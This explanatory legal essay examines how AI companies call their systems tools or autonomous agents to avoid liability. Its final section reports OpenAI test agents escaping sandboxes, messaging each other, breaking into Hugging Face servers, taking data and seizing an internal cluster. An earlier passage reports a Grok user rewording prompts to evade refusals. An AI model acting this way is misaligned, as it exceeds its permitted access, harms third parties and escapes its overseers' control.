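# When AI companies call their systems autonomous in one dispute and tools in another, and how the law can respond

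## Two descriptions of the same system, and what turns on each

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. It might book a trip, answer customers' questions or order stock for a shop. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts "copilots", which write something on request, with "autopilots", which act on a user's behalf. When an autopilot causes a loss or makes something valuable, a court may have to treat what it did as the act of a particular person or company. This legal step, called attribution, determines who pays for the loss or owns what was made.

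A company can describe its AI system as a tool that only carries out what a person directs, or as an autonomous system that chooses its own actions. It may find the first description useful in one dispute and the second in another.

Varnholt, an invented company, sells an AI agent that runs the refrigeration in food warehouses and tries to keep the electricity bill down. Varnholt is the developer because it built the agent, and a warehouse that uses the agent is the deployer. Varnholt's advertisements call the agent "autonomous" and say customers can set a target and go home. Its user terms call the agent "a tool" and make the customer responsible for everything it does. One July night, the price of electricity jumps and the agent switches off a warehouse's compressors for five hours. A load of fish thaws and refreezes, and forty people who eat it fall ill. Varnholt's lawyers now call the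 agent "unpredictable" and argue that nobody at the company could have foreseen this.

Real companies have used both descriptions, sometimes to escape liability and sometimes to claim a right:

| | To escape liability | To claim a right |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool description** | A supplier's terms make the customer responsible for whatever the AI agent does. | Perplexity compared its shopping assistant to a web browser, so that the user's right to enter Amazon's store would cover it. |
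| **Autonomy description** | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. | The inventor Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the author of an image and claimed the copyright himself. |

Air Canada's argument is an example of the autonomy defence, in which a defendant denies liability on the ground that the AI caused the harm by itself. This defence gets most of the attention, but Air Canada's attempt failed, as *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) recounts. Companies also try to escape liability by describing their systems as tools, probably far more often, because ordinary contracts treat the software as a tool. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), suppliers typically sell the software "as is", disclaim responsibility for its reliability, exclude lost profits and lost data, and cap their liability at the fees the customer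 paid. If the agent misprices a product or approves the wrong payment, the customer may bear the whole loss even if it configured everything correctly.

Companies also use "autonomous" in marketing, which fits neither column because the word brings in revenue but no legal right. *“Rogue” AI Agents*, from the law firm Hunton, argues that a vendor should not market agentic features as ready for business while disclaiming meaningful responsibility for unauthorised actions.

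### Whose tool?

In the Perplexity case, the argument that an AI agent is a tool both secured the agent's access to Amazon's store and defeated a claim against Perplexity. Perplexity makes a browser with an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026. In August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the judges held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

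That left two candidates, the user and Perplexity. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu explains that the company can be seen either as an extension of the user, like an ordinary browser, or as a separate visitor, like a friend whom the user sends to the shop and whom the shop may turn away. The district court took the second view. The Ninth Circuit took the first, because the Assistant ran in the browser on the user's own computer and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges left open whether a company's control over its agent could count as entry on different facts. As Wu notes, AI companies increasingly run agents on their own servers, so a court might decide differently about the same shopping task in a later case.

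Calling the software a tool rules it out as the responsible party, but leaves open whether the tool belongs, for legal purposes, to the person who gave the instruction or to the company that built and runs it. Varnholt's user terms implicitly treat it as belonging to the person who gave the instruction.

### Why an AI system can be neither a defendant nor a legal agent

A defendant must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that the law treats as one. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) states that robots are property, so nobody can sue one. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that, in practice, an AI agent also cannot pay damages or appear in court. English law starts from the same position, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how the law applies to new technology. The Taskforce reasons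 that because AI has no legal personality, liability for the harm it does must rest with people and companies, as Bird & Bird's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement on Liability* reports.

Some are unsure that this covers every case. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of the law in England and Wales, has warned of "liability gaps" in which no person is liable for what an AI system did. According to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood* (2025), it raised the possibility of giving AI systems legal personality but doubted that current ones were advanced enough to warrant it. Legal personality would do little for the forty diners unless the AI system also had money, and Lior calls AI systems "inherently insolvent". A company with no money presents a similar problem, but a court can occasionally make its owners pay its debts, which is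 known as veil-piercing.

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. A legal agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and whose acts can bind that principal. Both must consent to the relationship. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that software does not fit this definition because it cannot consent, and because the law disciplines legal agents through penalties, such as lost pay and damages, which have no effect on a program. The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American common law, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

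Agency law is useful here because it long ago dealt with principals who wanted to keep the profitable contracts a legal agent made and disown the bad ones. Desai and Riedl write that if principals could do this, third parties could never rely on a legal agent, and delegation would decline. The law therefore binds principals to the authorised deals they regret as well as the ones they like.

### How liability reaches a company

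With the software out of the running, the diners have several routes to Varnholt or the warehouse.

To prove negligence, the diners would have to show that Varnholt owed them a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this made them ill. Under one classic test, the Learned Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is careless when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose that a fixed temperature limit would have cost Varnholt $5,000, and that without it there was a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $2 million loss. P × L is then $20,000, so Varnholt was careless. However, Lior observes that for AI there is no agreement yet on the precautions, the likelihood of harm or its severity, and concludes that negligence is for now a poor measure of liability.

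A company that uses the autonomy defence usually argues that the harm was not foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person would not have expected harm of that kind. Whether that is true depends on how broadly the harm is described. Varnholt could not have foreseen that the agent would switch off these compressors in this warehouse for five hours on this night, but it could easily have foreseen that an agent told to cut the electricity bill might save power by letting food get warm. Lior argues that courts should use the broad description, because AI companies sell their systems knowing that they sometimes pursue goals in unintended ways. Under the narrow description, the companies could escape liability for almost any such failure. American law leaves the choice largely to the judge or jury, so the defence is still available to a company that can get the question framed narrowly.

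Under strict product liability, the diners would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect made them ill, but not that Varnholt had been careless. The rule doesn't fit software well, because courts developed it for physical goods. In disputes over a defective design, courts also tend to compare costs and risks, much as they do when deciding whether someone was careless.

Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrongful act because of one's relation to them. An employer pays for harm an employee does in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong, but not for harm done on a private outing (which lawyers call a "frolic"). Lior would extend the rule to AI by analogy, and thinks it would fit rather well because an AI agent has no private activities to exclude. The responsible party would be whoever had the most power to monitor and direct the system,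 often the developer at first and the deployer later. This would go beyond ordinary vicarious liability, which starts from a wrongful act by a person, because software has no legal duties to breach.

Comparative fault divides the damages among the parties in proportion to their blame. Say the diners' losses come to $1 million and a jury puts 70 per cent of the blame on Varnholt and 30 per cent on the warehouse, whose night manager ignored an alarm. Where each defendant pays only its own share, Varnholt owes $700,000 and the warehouse $300,000. If Varnholt could persuade the jury to put half the blame on the agent, nobody would pay that half, and the diners would be $500,000 short. Lior would avoid this by making everyone who controlled the system jointly and severally liable, which lets the victim collect the full sum from any of them.

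### A test for real inconsistency

Varnholt's three descriptions look hypocritical. Whether they contradict one another is a narrower question that matters because estoppel, a family of rules that stop a party from going back on an earlier position, generally requires a real conflict. Two statements conflict when they concern the same system in the same period and give incompatible answers to the same factual question.

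Amazon's conduct fails the first condition because it involves two different systems. As Wu points out, while Amazon was suing Perplexity, it ran its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", which completes purchases on other retailers' sites. Amazon could describe each system truthfully without contradicting itself, though one can still call its conduct a double standard.

The period matters because developers keep changing their products. Hunton advises customers to find out whether a supplier can change an agent's functions after the sale, through a new model or integration. A statement about Varnholt's agent may have been true in January and false by July.

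Asking the factual question resolves most apparent contradictions. If "tool" in Varnholt's terms means only that the customer agrees to bear the losses, the word does not describe how the agent works. Likewise, when the Ninth Circuit said "tool," it was interpreting one word in a statute. But if Varnholt's terms state that the agent acts only on the customer's specific instructions, that is a factual claim, and it is contradicted by the advertisement telling customers to set a target and go home.

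A system can be both "under control" and "unpredictable." Varnholt chose the goal, gave the agent power over the compressors, and could have built in a temperature limit that no instruction would override, so the system's design was under its control. But nobody at the company could have predicted what the system would do when the price jumped at two in the morning. Desai and Riedl illustrate this with a chess program. Confined to the board, it tries to win within the rules, but with wider powers it might distract its opponent or make illegal moves. It would then be correctly pursuing the goal its programmers set, by methods they never wanted. The same article can therefore consistently define AI agents as software that can act autonomously and later call them tools.

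The law has dealt with partial control before. Kolt quotes the Restatement's remark that a principal's control over a human legal agent is always incomplete, since "no agent is an automaton". Employers cannot predict everything their employees will do, but they are still liable for the harm that results.

In a real contradiction, Varnholt would assure a food-safety inspector in May that its tests show the agent will always keep freezers below −18 °C. In September, with the software unchanged, it would tell a court that nobody could have known, in May or since, whether the agent would keep them cold, so one of the two statements would be false.

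### The dispute over the word "agent"

Some critics think that calling AI systems agents does harm well before any lawsuit. In *Agents without Agency*, a paper for the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another, along with accountability, rather than a property a model has to some degree. The paper closely examines six definitions of "agent" that AI researchers published in the 1990s. All six included control over behaviour, but only one included any form of accountability. Timaite and Castelle argue that persuading the public that models are agents can shift blame from the company to the software, and that legal personality for AI would go further by opening the way to "agency washing", in which corporations avoid liability for what their products do.

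The paper's evidence is about how researchers define a word. It does not show that judges, juries or the public blame companies less when they hear that word. An experiment by Stuart and Kneer, which the paper cites, instead suggests that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable.

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes a more practical argument, that a statute under which an AI "makes a decision" blurs the line between the software's output and somebody's choice to act on it. It proposes reserving "decide" for people and institutions and naming the actors. Instead of saying "AI verifies identity", a law can specify which contractor runs which face-matching software, and at what threshold. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) are harsher in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information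 Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group. They call human-like language a marketing device and "a convenient rhetorical tactic" for companies that want distance from the harm their products cause. They want everyone to call the systems products, which is close to the tool description but is used here against the developer.

The defence of agency language is that it is often accurate. Brookings concedes that "agent" has a legitimate technical origin as the name for a system that selects actions in an environment to optimise some measure of performance, which is what Varnholt's agent did. Fernando (2026), in *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies*, fears that companies will use claims of AI consciousness to shield themselves from liability, yet accepts that the "emotion concepts" researchers find inside a model can help them predict harmful actions. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The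 Phantom Agent*, argue that conduct can count as intentional in law without a mind behind it. They would treat AI systems as agents that are not persons and attribute the systems' conduct to identifiable human principals, so the law could use agency language and still hold companies responsible.

Flat language also has drawbacks. Clifford Chance attributes part of the gap in customers' protection to contracts written for passive software under human direction, which is what the word "tool" implies. A warehouse that buys "a tool" may not think to ask what it can switch off by itself. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji also argued that the industry claimed more autonomy for its systems than they had. That argument is weaker now, because Hunton describes reports of an agent that escaped its test environment and, over several days, gained access to accounts on separate services. The critics' drafting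 advice still holds. "The agent switched off the compressors" is true, and a lawyer for the diners would add that Varnholt gave it the power to do so and set no limit on the temperature.

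## Three companies that denied responsibility for their software: Air Canada, Workday and xAI

The three companies' denials would each leave someone or something else responsible for what the software did. Air Canada's argument left only the chatbot to hold responsible. Workday, which sells hiring software, points to the employers who buy it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, points to the people who type requests into Grok, its chatbot and image generator. Only the Air Canada dispute has ended in a ruling on liability, and less than C$1,000 was at stake.

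### Air Canada and the separate chatbot

The facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. It answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the answer linked to the airline's bereavement policy, which excluded claims made after the trip.

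Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay.

Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that his reliance caused a loss. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care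 to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada objected that the correct information was elsewhere on its site. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust the bereavement page more than the chatbot, or check one part of a website against another. He also accepted that Moffatt had suffered a loss, since he would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the fare was about C$380 each way, which came to C$979.48 for the two flights with taxes and charges, and the airline offered no other figure. Rivers awarded C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the order to C$812.02. (The two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, but the tribunal used C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost C$10 to a slip in the arithmetic.)

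The case is famous for paragraph 27. According to Rivers, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is therefore the tribunal's reading of the argument, and nothing in the decision shows that anyone at Air Canada used it.

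As Rivers summarised it, Air Canada's argument covered human staff as well as software, so it would have freed the airline from liability for a call-centre worker who gave a customer the wrong fare. That would contradict the ordinary rule of vicarious liability. Rivers described another part of the airline's response as boilerplate, and this argument may also have been boilerplate, written without chatbots in mind.

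Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot, though interactive, was still just part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, which mattered because Air Canada had told the tribunal nothing about it. The reasoning is harder to apply when software acts outside its owner's website, as Varnholt's agent did when it switched off the compressors.

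A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, and this one tested a weak version of the defence. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract terms that apply to its passengers, but did not file a copy of the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved any contractual defence. A company with good lawyers would have filed the contract and probably explained how the chatbot came to give a wrong answer. In California, a statute known as AB 316 now bars a company from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

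### Workday and the employers who buy its software

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday in federal court in California. Employers use Workday's software to screen job applicants, and Mobley alleges that its AI-based recommendations discriminate by race, age and disability. The legal theory is disparate impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The law firm Fisher Phillips points to one application that Mobley sent at 12:55 a.m. He received the rejection at 1:50 a.m., when a person was unlikely to be reading applications.

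According to Maynard Nexsen, Workday argued that the federal discrimination statutes did not apply to it because it did not qualify as an "employer" of the applicants. On this view, its customers did the hiring and it only supplied the software. Law and the Workplace (2025) explains that Mobley alleged Workday had acted as the employers' agent, not as the employer itself, and the statutes count an employer's agent as an employer.

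"Agent" has its legal meaning here, and the agent is Workday, which used the software to do the work. The objections to treating software as a legal agent do not apply, because Workday is a company that can consent to act for its customers and can pay damages.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claim go ahead on this basis. According to Akin, she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, and she relied heavily on how much the software decided. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* quotes her view that Workday's role was "no less significant because it allegedly happens through artificial intelligence". She thought that "an artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers could "potentially gut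 anti-discrimination laws", as quoted by Epstein Becker Green.

Suppose an employer hires an outside recruiter who rejects every applicant over fifty. The recruiter has taken over part of the employer's job, and the law can hold the recruiter liable for doing it unlawfully. Applicants are no better off if a program does the same sorting. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) quotes Lin's warning that if the program's seller could escape liability where the recruiter could not, companies could avoid the consequences of unlawful hiring by claiming that the job "has been handed over to someone else", in this case to AI.

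The ruling makes it risky for a supplier to call its software autonomous, because the more the software decides by itself, the easier it is to show that customers have delegated hiring to the supplier. Advertising that the software can do a recruiter's job therefore helps applicants who sue the supplier.

Workday later made a related argument under California's employment discrimination law, that as a legal agent it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin rejected this argument in an order of 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she followed a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, under which an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. If Workday's liability depended on its customers', applicants might have to prove a case against every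 employer Workday had screened them for before they could hold Workday itself liable.

In the same order, Lin described Workday as taking part in the alleged discrimination in California, where it has its headquarters, "through its algorithmic decision-making tools". Workday had argued that California law did not cover applicants who lived and applied elsewhere. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin had called this position "odd" at a hearing a week earlier, because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all fifty states.

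No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Lin has so far decided only that the applicants may try to prove it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over forty to bring their age claims together, in a group that may number millions. Workday responded that the suit had no merit and the decision was only preliminary (Holland & Knight, 2025). It then argued that federal age law doesn't protect job applicants against disparate impact, and cited decisions by two federal appeals courts in support (HR Dive). Lin let the claims proceed anyway, and on 6 July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, so the case continues before her. Workday has also won some points. The applicants may not add a theory that it is liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff, and it need not hand over its bias-testing results, which attorney-client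 privilege protects.

### xAI and the people who use Grok

In December 2025, xAI opened Grok's image generation to all users of X, the social network that Musk also owns. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes how users could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok would post the result publicly in reply. People soon used it on photographs of strangers, with instructions such as "Remove her clothes". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced roughly three million sexualised images in about eleven days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature on 8 January 2026.

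A week later Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York. According to Newsday, she alleges that Grok altered a photograph of her at fourteen, fully dressed, to show her in a bikini. Other images showed St. Clair, who is Jewish, as an adult in sexualised positions and in a bikini covered with swastikas. In her complaint, she calls Grok unreasonably dangerous as designed and a public nuisance. She also tries to avoid Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Verge quotes her complaint: "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation." If that is right, Grok's images are not users' posts and Section 230 does not apply.

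xAI moved her case to federal court and, on the same day, sued her in Texas. It argued that its terms of service required her to sue there, although it had updated those terms the day after she told the company that she intended to sue, as Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* reports. One way she had supposedly accepted them was by asking Grok to delete the pictures. St. Clair replied, in Fortune (2026), that the terms were irrelevant because she was suing over images made of her without her consent, and not over her own use of the platform.

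The New York court has ruled only on preliminary matters and has not decided who is responsible for the images. In January it refused to order an immediate stop to the images, but it told xAI to explain why it should not issue such an order later and asked why the case should not move to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). It later ordered the transfer. In July the judge refused to delay the move while St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). In August xAI asked the Texas court to let its own suit against St. Clair proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

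Some other courts have been less willing to accept xAI's terms or its choice of court. On 13 August 2026 a federal court in California held that Grok's terms did not bind a user who had signed up. Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, blames the design of the sign-up screen, which xAI could easily have fixed. In September another California federal judge declined to pause a proposed class action over Grok's images or transfer it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. A Dutch case seems to have gone beyond procedure. King Law, a firm seeking clients with claims over Grok, reports that an Amsterdam court threatened xAI in March with a fine of €100,000 a day if it kept generating and distributing nude images of people without their consent.

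The dispute with St. Clair has mostly been about where the case should be heard. xAI's argument that users are responsible is clearer in two other cases.

In July 2026, xAI sued a Grok user, Terry Harwood, who was already facing criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. The suit is thought to be the first by an AI company against a user over what the company's own system produced, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. xAI alleges that Harwood opened accounts under false names, asked Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual images, and kept rewording his requests to get round its refusals. In its complaint, quoted in Riverfront Times' *Grok User Taken to Court for Creating CSAM*, xAI called this "a calculated scheme to weaponize Plaintiff's tool for criminal ends". xAI also said it had suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent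 more than 73,000 reports to the US centre that collects evidence of child abuse images.

The other case is xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against tools that make realistic nude images of identifiable people. xAI argues that the law, which took effect in August 2026, violates free speech. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes xAI's own descriptions of its image generator, Grok Imagine, as a "tool" and a "product" whose output is "images and videos that users create". In September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", according to the office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). An appeals court has since sided with xAI and put the law on hold, according to CBS News'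 *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

### Whether the companies contradicted themselves

Air Canada comes close to meeting the test for real inconsistency, which requires conflicting statements about the same system, in the same period, on the same factual question. Its representative wrote in February 2023 that the airline would be able to update the chatbot, and the airline later told the tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. But the first statement is about who could change the software and the second is about who must pay, so both could be sincere. The first statement was still damaging, because it is hard to treat a chatbot as responsible for its own actions when the airline has said it could correct them.

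In Workday's case, it is the applicants who claim that the software makes hiring decisions. Workday's position that it is not an employer is a legal one, compatible with almost any account of how the software works. Workday would contradict itself if, for example, it promised customers that its software rejects unsuitable candidates without anyone reading their applications, and then told the court that a recruiter makes every rejection. The bias-testing results could also have shown whether the company's public account of its software matched what it knew, but the applicants will not see them.

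xAI has made more statements, and some look inconsistent at first. In the Harwood complaint it calls Grok a tool and also states that Grok "refused" requests. A tool does not ordinarily refuse anything, but the word describes a safety filter that blocked some of Harwood's prompts, and a filter is part of a product.

A more serious pair of statements involves SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026. SpaceX warned investors in its share sale documents, which Minnesota's memorandum quotes, that it "may not have insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use its AI. About two months later, xAI described in the Harwood complaint a system that had detected and reported tens of thousands of cases. Both statements concern how much the company knows about what its users do, and they cover roughly the same period. They are compatible, because "may not" commits SpaceX to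 very little, and a company can catch many abusers while missing others. If SpaceX had told investors that it could not see what people did with Grok, one of the statements would have been false.

Minnesota's lawyers also argue that xAI cannot both call Grok a tool and claim free-speech protection for it. xAI is more consistent than they suggest, because it holds that users create the images and that it may defend those users' rights along with its own business. The state's better point is that xAI is an odd representative for the users whom the law affects, since it forbids them to make nude images of real people and has sued one who allegedly did.

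xAI's opponents also choose descriptions of Grok that suit their cases. Minnesota argues that "facilitating content generation by users is all that Grok Imagine does" to defeat the free-speech claim. St. Clair needs almost the opposite description, that Grok's images are xAI's own creation, to keep Section 230 out of her case. Neither has contradicted itself, because they are different parties with different claims, but xAI could quote the state's memorandum against St. Clair.

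### When it is fair to blame the user or the customer

A manufacturer is not normally liable for misuse that it had no reason to expect. If the warehouse's night manager had used a stolen password to remove a temperature limit that Varnholt had built into its agent, Varnholt would have a good defence. xAI gives a similar account of Harwood, alleging that he created false identities and reworded his requests until a safeguard failed. If that is true, he plainly did wrong, and it is reasonable for xAI to seek damages from him.

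The defence is much weaker for the pictures of early January. According to the class action, users simply asked Grok to remove a woman's clothes, and Grok did so and published the result. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI over sexualised images of herself. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that her claim focuses on Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gives the model. Her lawyers allege that the prompt said Grok had no restrictions on adult sexual content and should "assume good intent". If so, users did not have to defeat a safeguard to get such images, because xAI had instructed Grok to comply.

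Misuse also becomes easier to foresee as it becomes more common. xAI presents its 73,000 reports as proof that it enforces its rules, and they are some evidence of that. They also show that by the summer of 2026 xAI knew people were trying to make such material in very large numbers, which will make it harder for the company to describe new cases as a surprise.

X's design adds to the company's share of responsibility. Lawfare points out that observers had expected such images to come mainly from open-source models and circulate in private chats. Because Grok was built into X, users could create, publish and reshare the images in one product. Users chose what to request, but xAI and X had arranged for the results to be public.

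A company's terms can settle whether it or its customer bears a loss, but nobody agrees to those terms by appearing in a photograph. This may be why it matters so much to xAI that St. Clair asked Grok to delete the images, since her request lets the company treat her as a user too. A victim also often cannot sue the user whom the company blames. Minnesota's memorandum cites testimony that more than half of victims do not know who made the images. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that a lawyer for the state told the court that action against users comes "only after the fact", once somebody has seen the image, reported it and found a person whom a court can reach.

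Workday's version of the argument is stronger when an employer sets the hiring rule itself. If a hospital tells the software to reject anyone without a nursing licence, the hospital has made the decision and the software only applies it, so Workday could fairly object to being sued over that rule. But according to Maatman and colleagues, the applicants allege in their latest complaint that hiring algorithms can treat signs such as medical leave as indications of poor health and screen people out on that basis. If this happened, an employer might never learn of it, and the company that built the software would be far better placed than any of its customers to find and remove the pattern. Lin's emphasis on delegated decisions is consistent with this distinction, although she has not yet had to apply it to evidence about how Workday's software behaves.

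Air Canada had the weakest defense of the three. Its chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, and a careful customer might have clicked the link. But the airline ran the website and chose to have a chatbot answer questions there, and Moffatt only asked it a question and believed the answer.

xAI has also acknowledged some control over what Grok produces. One of its declarations in the Minnesota case, as the state's lawyers describe it, calls nudification an "image-editing feature" that the company can deactivate selectively. A user who asks for an unlawful image is at fault even if xAI could have blocked the request, and xAI may be at fault for leaving the feature on. Where comparative fault applies, a jury could blame both. In St. Clair's case, no court has reached that question.

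## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the agents, set their task and run them on its own computers. Unlike Workday and xAI, it had no customer or user to blame, so it could blame only the software.

### The break-in

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and did not intend to attack Hugging Face. Each agent had to attack a program and extract a hidden answer from it. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were not supposed to have internet access.

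The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but the agents rarely gave up on those, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were stuck found a way onto the internet and left messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login details exposed online. Over the next few days the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data, looking for help with the test. Most already had the right answer, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

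Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports, citing the state's complaint, that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity the same day, and two days later the company announced that the agents were its own.

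### What OpenAI said in July and August

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". The models are the subject of most of its sentences about the attack: they found the weaknesses, gained access and inferred where the answers might be. But OpenAI also reported that it had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and had run the test without its usual safeguards, which were "intentionally not enabled" because the aim was to measure what the models could do.

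Headlines tended to mention only the models' part in this. ABC7 reported that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. In November, The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) still described agents that "went rogue". Neither phrase is in OpenAI's July statement. The company came closest in August, when it wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". This narrower claim means that no employee told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It would still be true if employees had launched the agents, told them to exploit software and left the safeguards off.

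ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also spoke of autonomy, calling the break-in the "first autonomous agent cyber attack" on 25 July. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, so he evidently did not think the agents' autonomy relieved the company of responsibility.

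For a month OpenAI gave few details. Its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July and said the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The account that followed on 26 August was much franker. OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and listed failings of its own:

- In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet.
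- In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff closed some of the gaps, and testing resumed before the company understood what the agents had been doing.
- The company had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run that software on these tests. It estimates that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
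- In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI accepted responsibility in the everyday sense but did not admit liability, since it did not say that it had broken a law or owed anyone damages. It also does not appear to have used the autonomy defence in court over the incident. In its public statements, OpenAI explained why the agents behaved as they did but did not claim that this excused the company.

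Some observers thought the July statement was closer to advertising than confession. Straight Arrow reports that Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, wrote that if he had committed a hacking felony, "my press release would have been written by lawyers, not my marketing team". That is a fair criticism of the July statement, which stressed how capable OpenAI's models were. It fits the August statement less well, because a company's own statements are usually admissible against it. California's rules of evidence stop a plaintiff from using repairs made after an accident to prove earlier negligence, but they do not generally exclude a company's description of what it had failed to do beforehand.

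Two statements come close to contradicting each other. In July OpenAI wrote that its tests ran "in a highly isolated environment". According to the August timeline, an agent had first got onto the internet on 26 May, through the same internal service that the July tests relied on. The most likely explanation is ignorance, since OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. A court could still ask why OpenAI told the public that its tests were highly isolated when it did not know how isolated they were.

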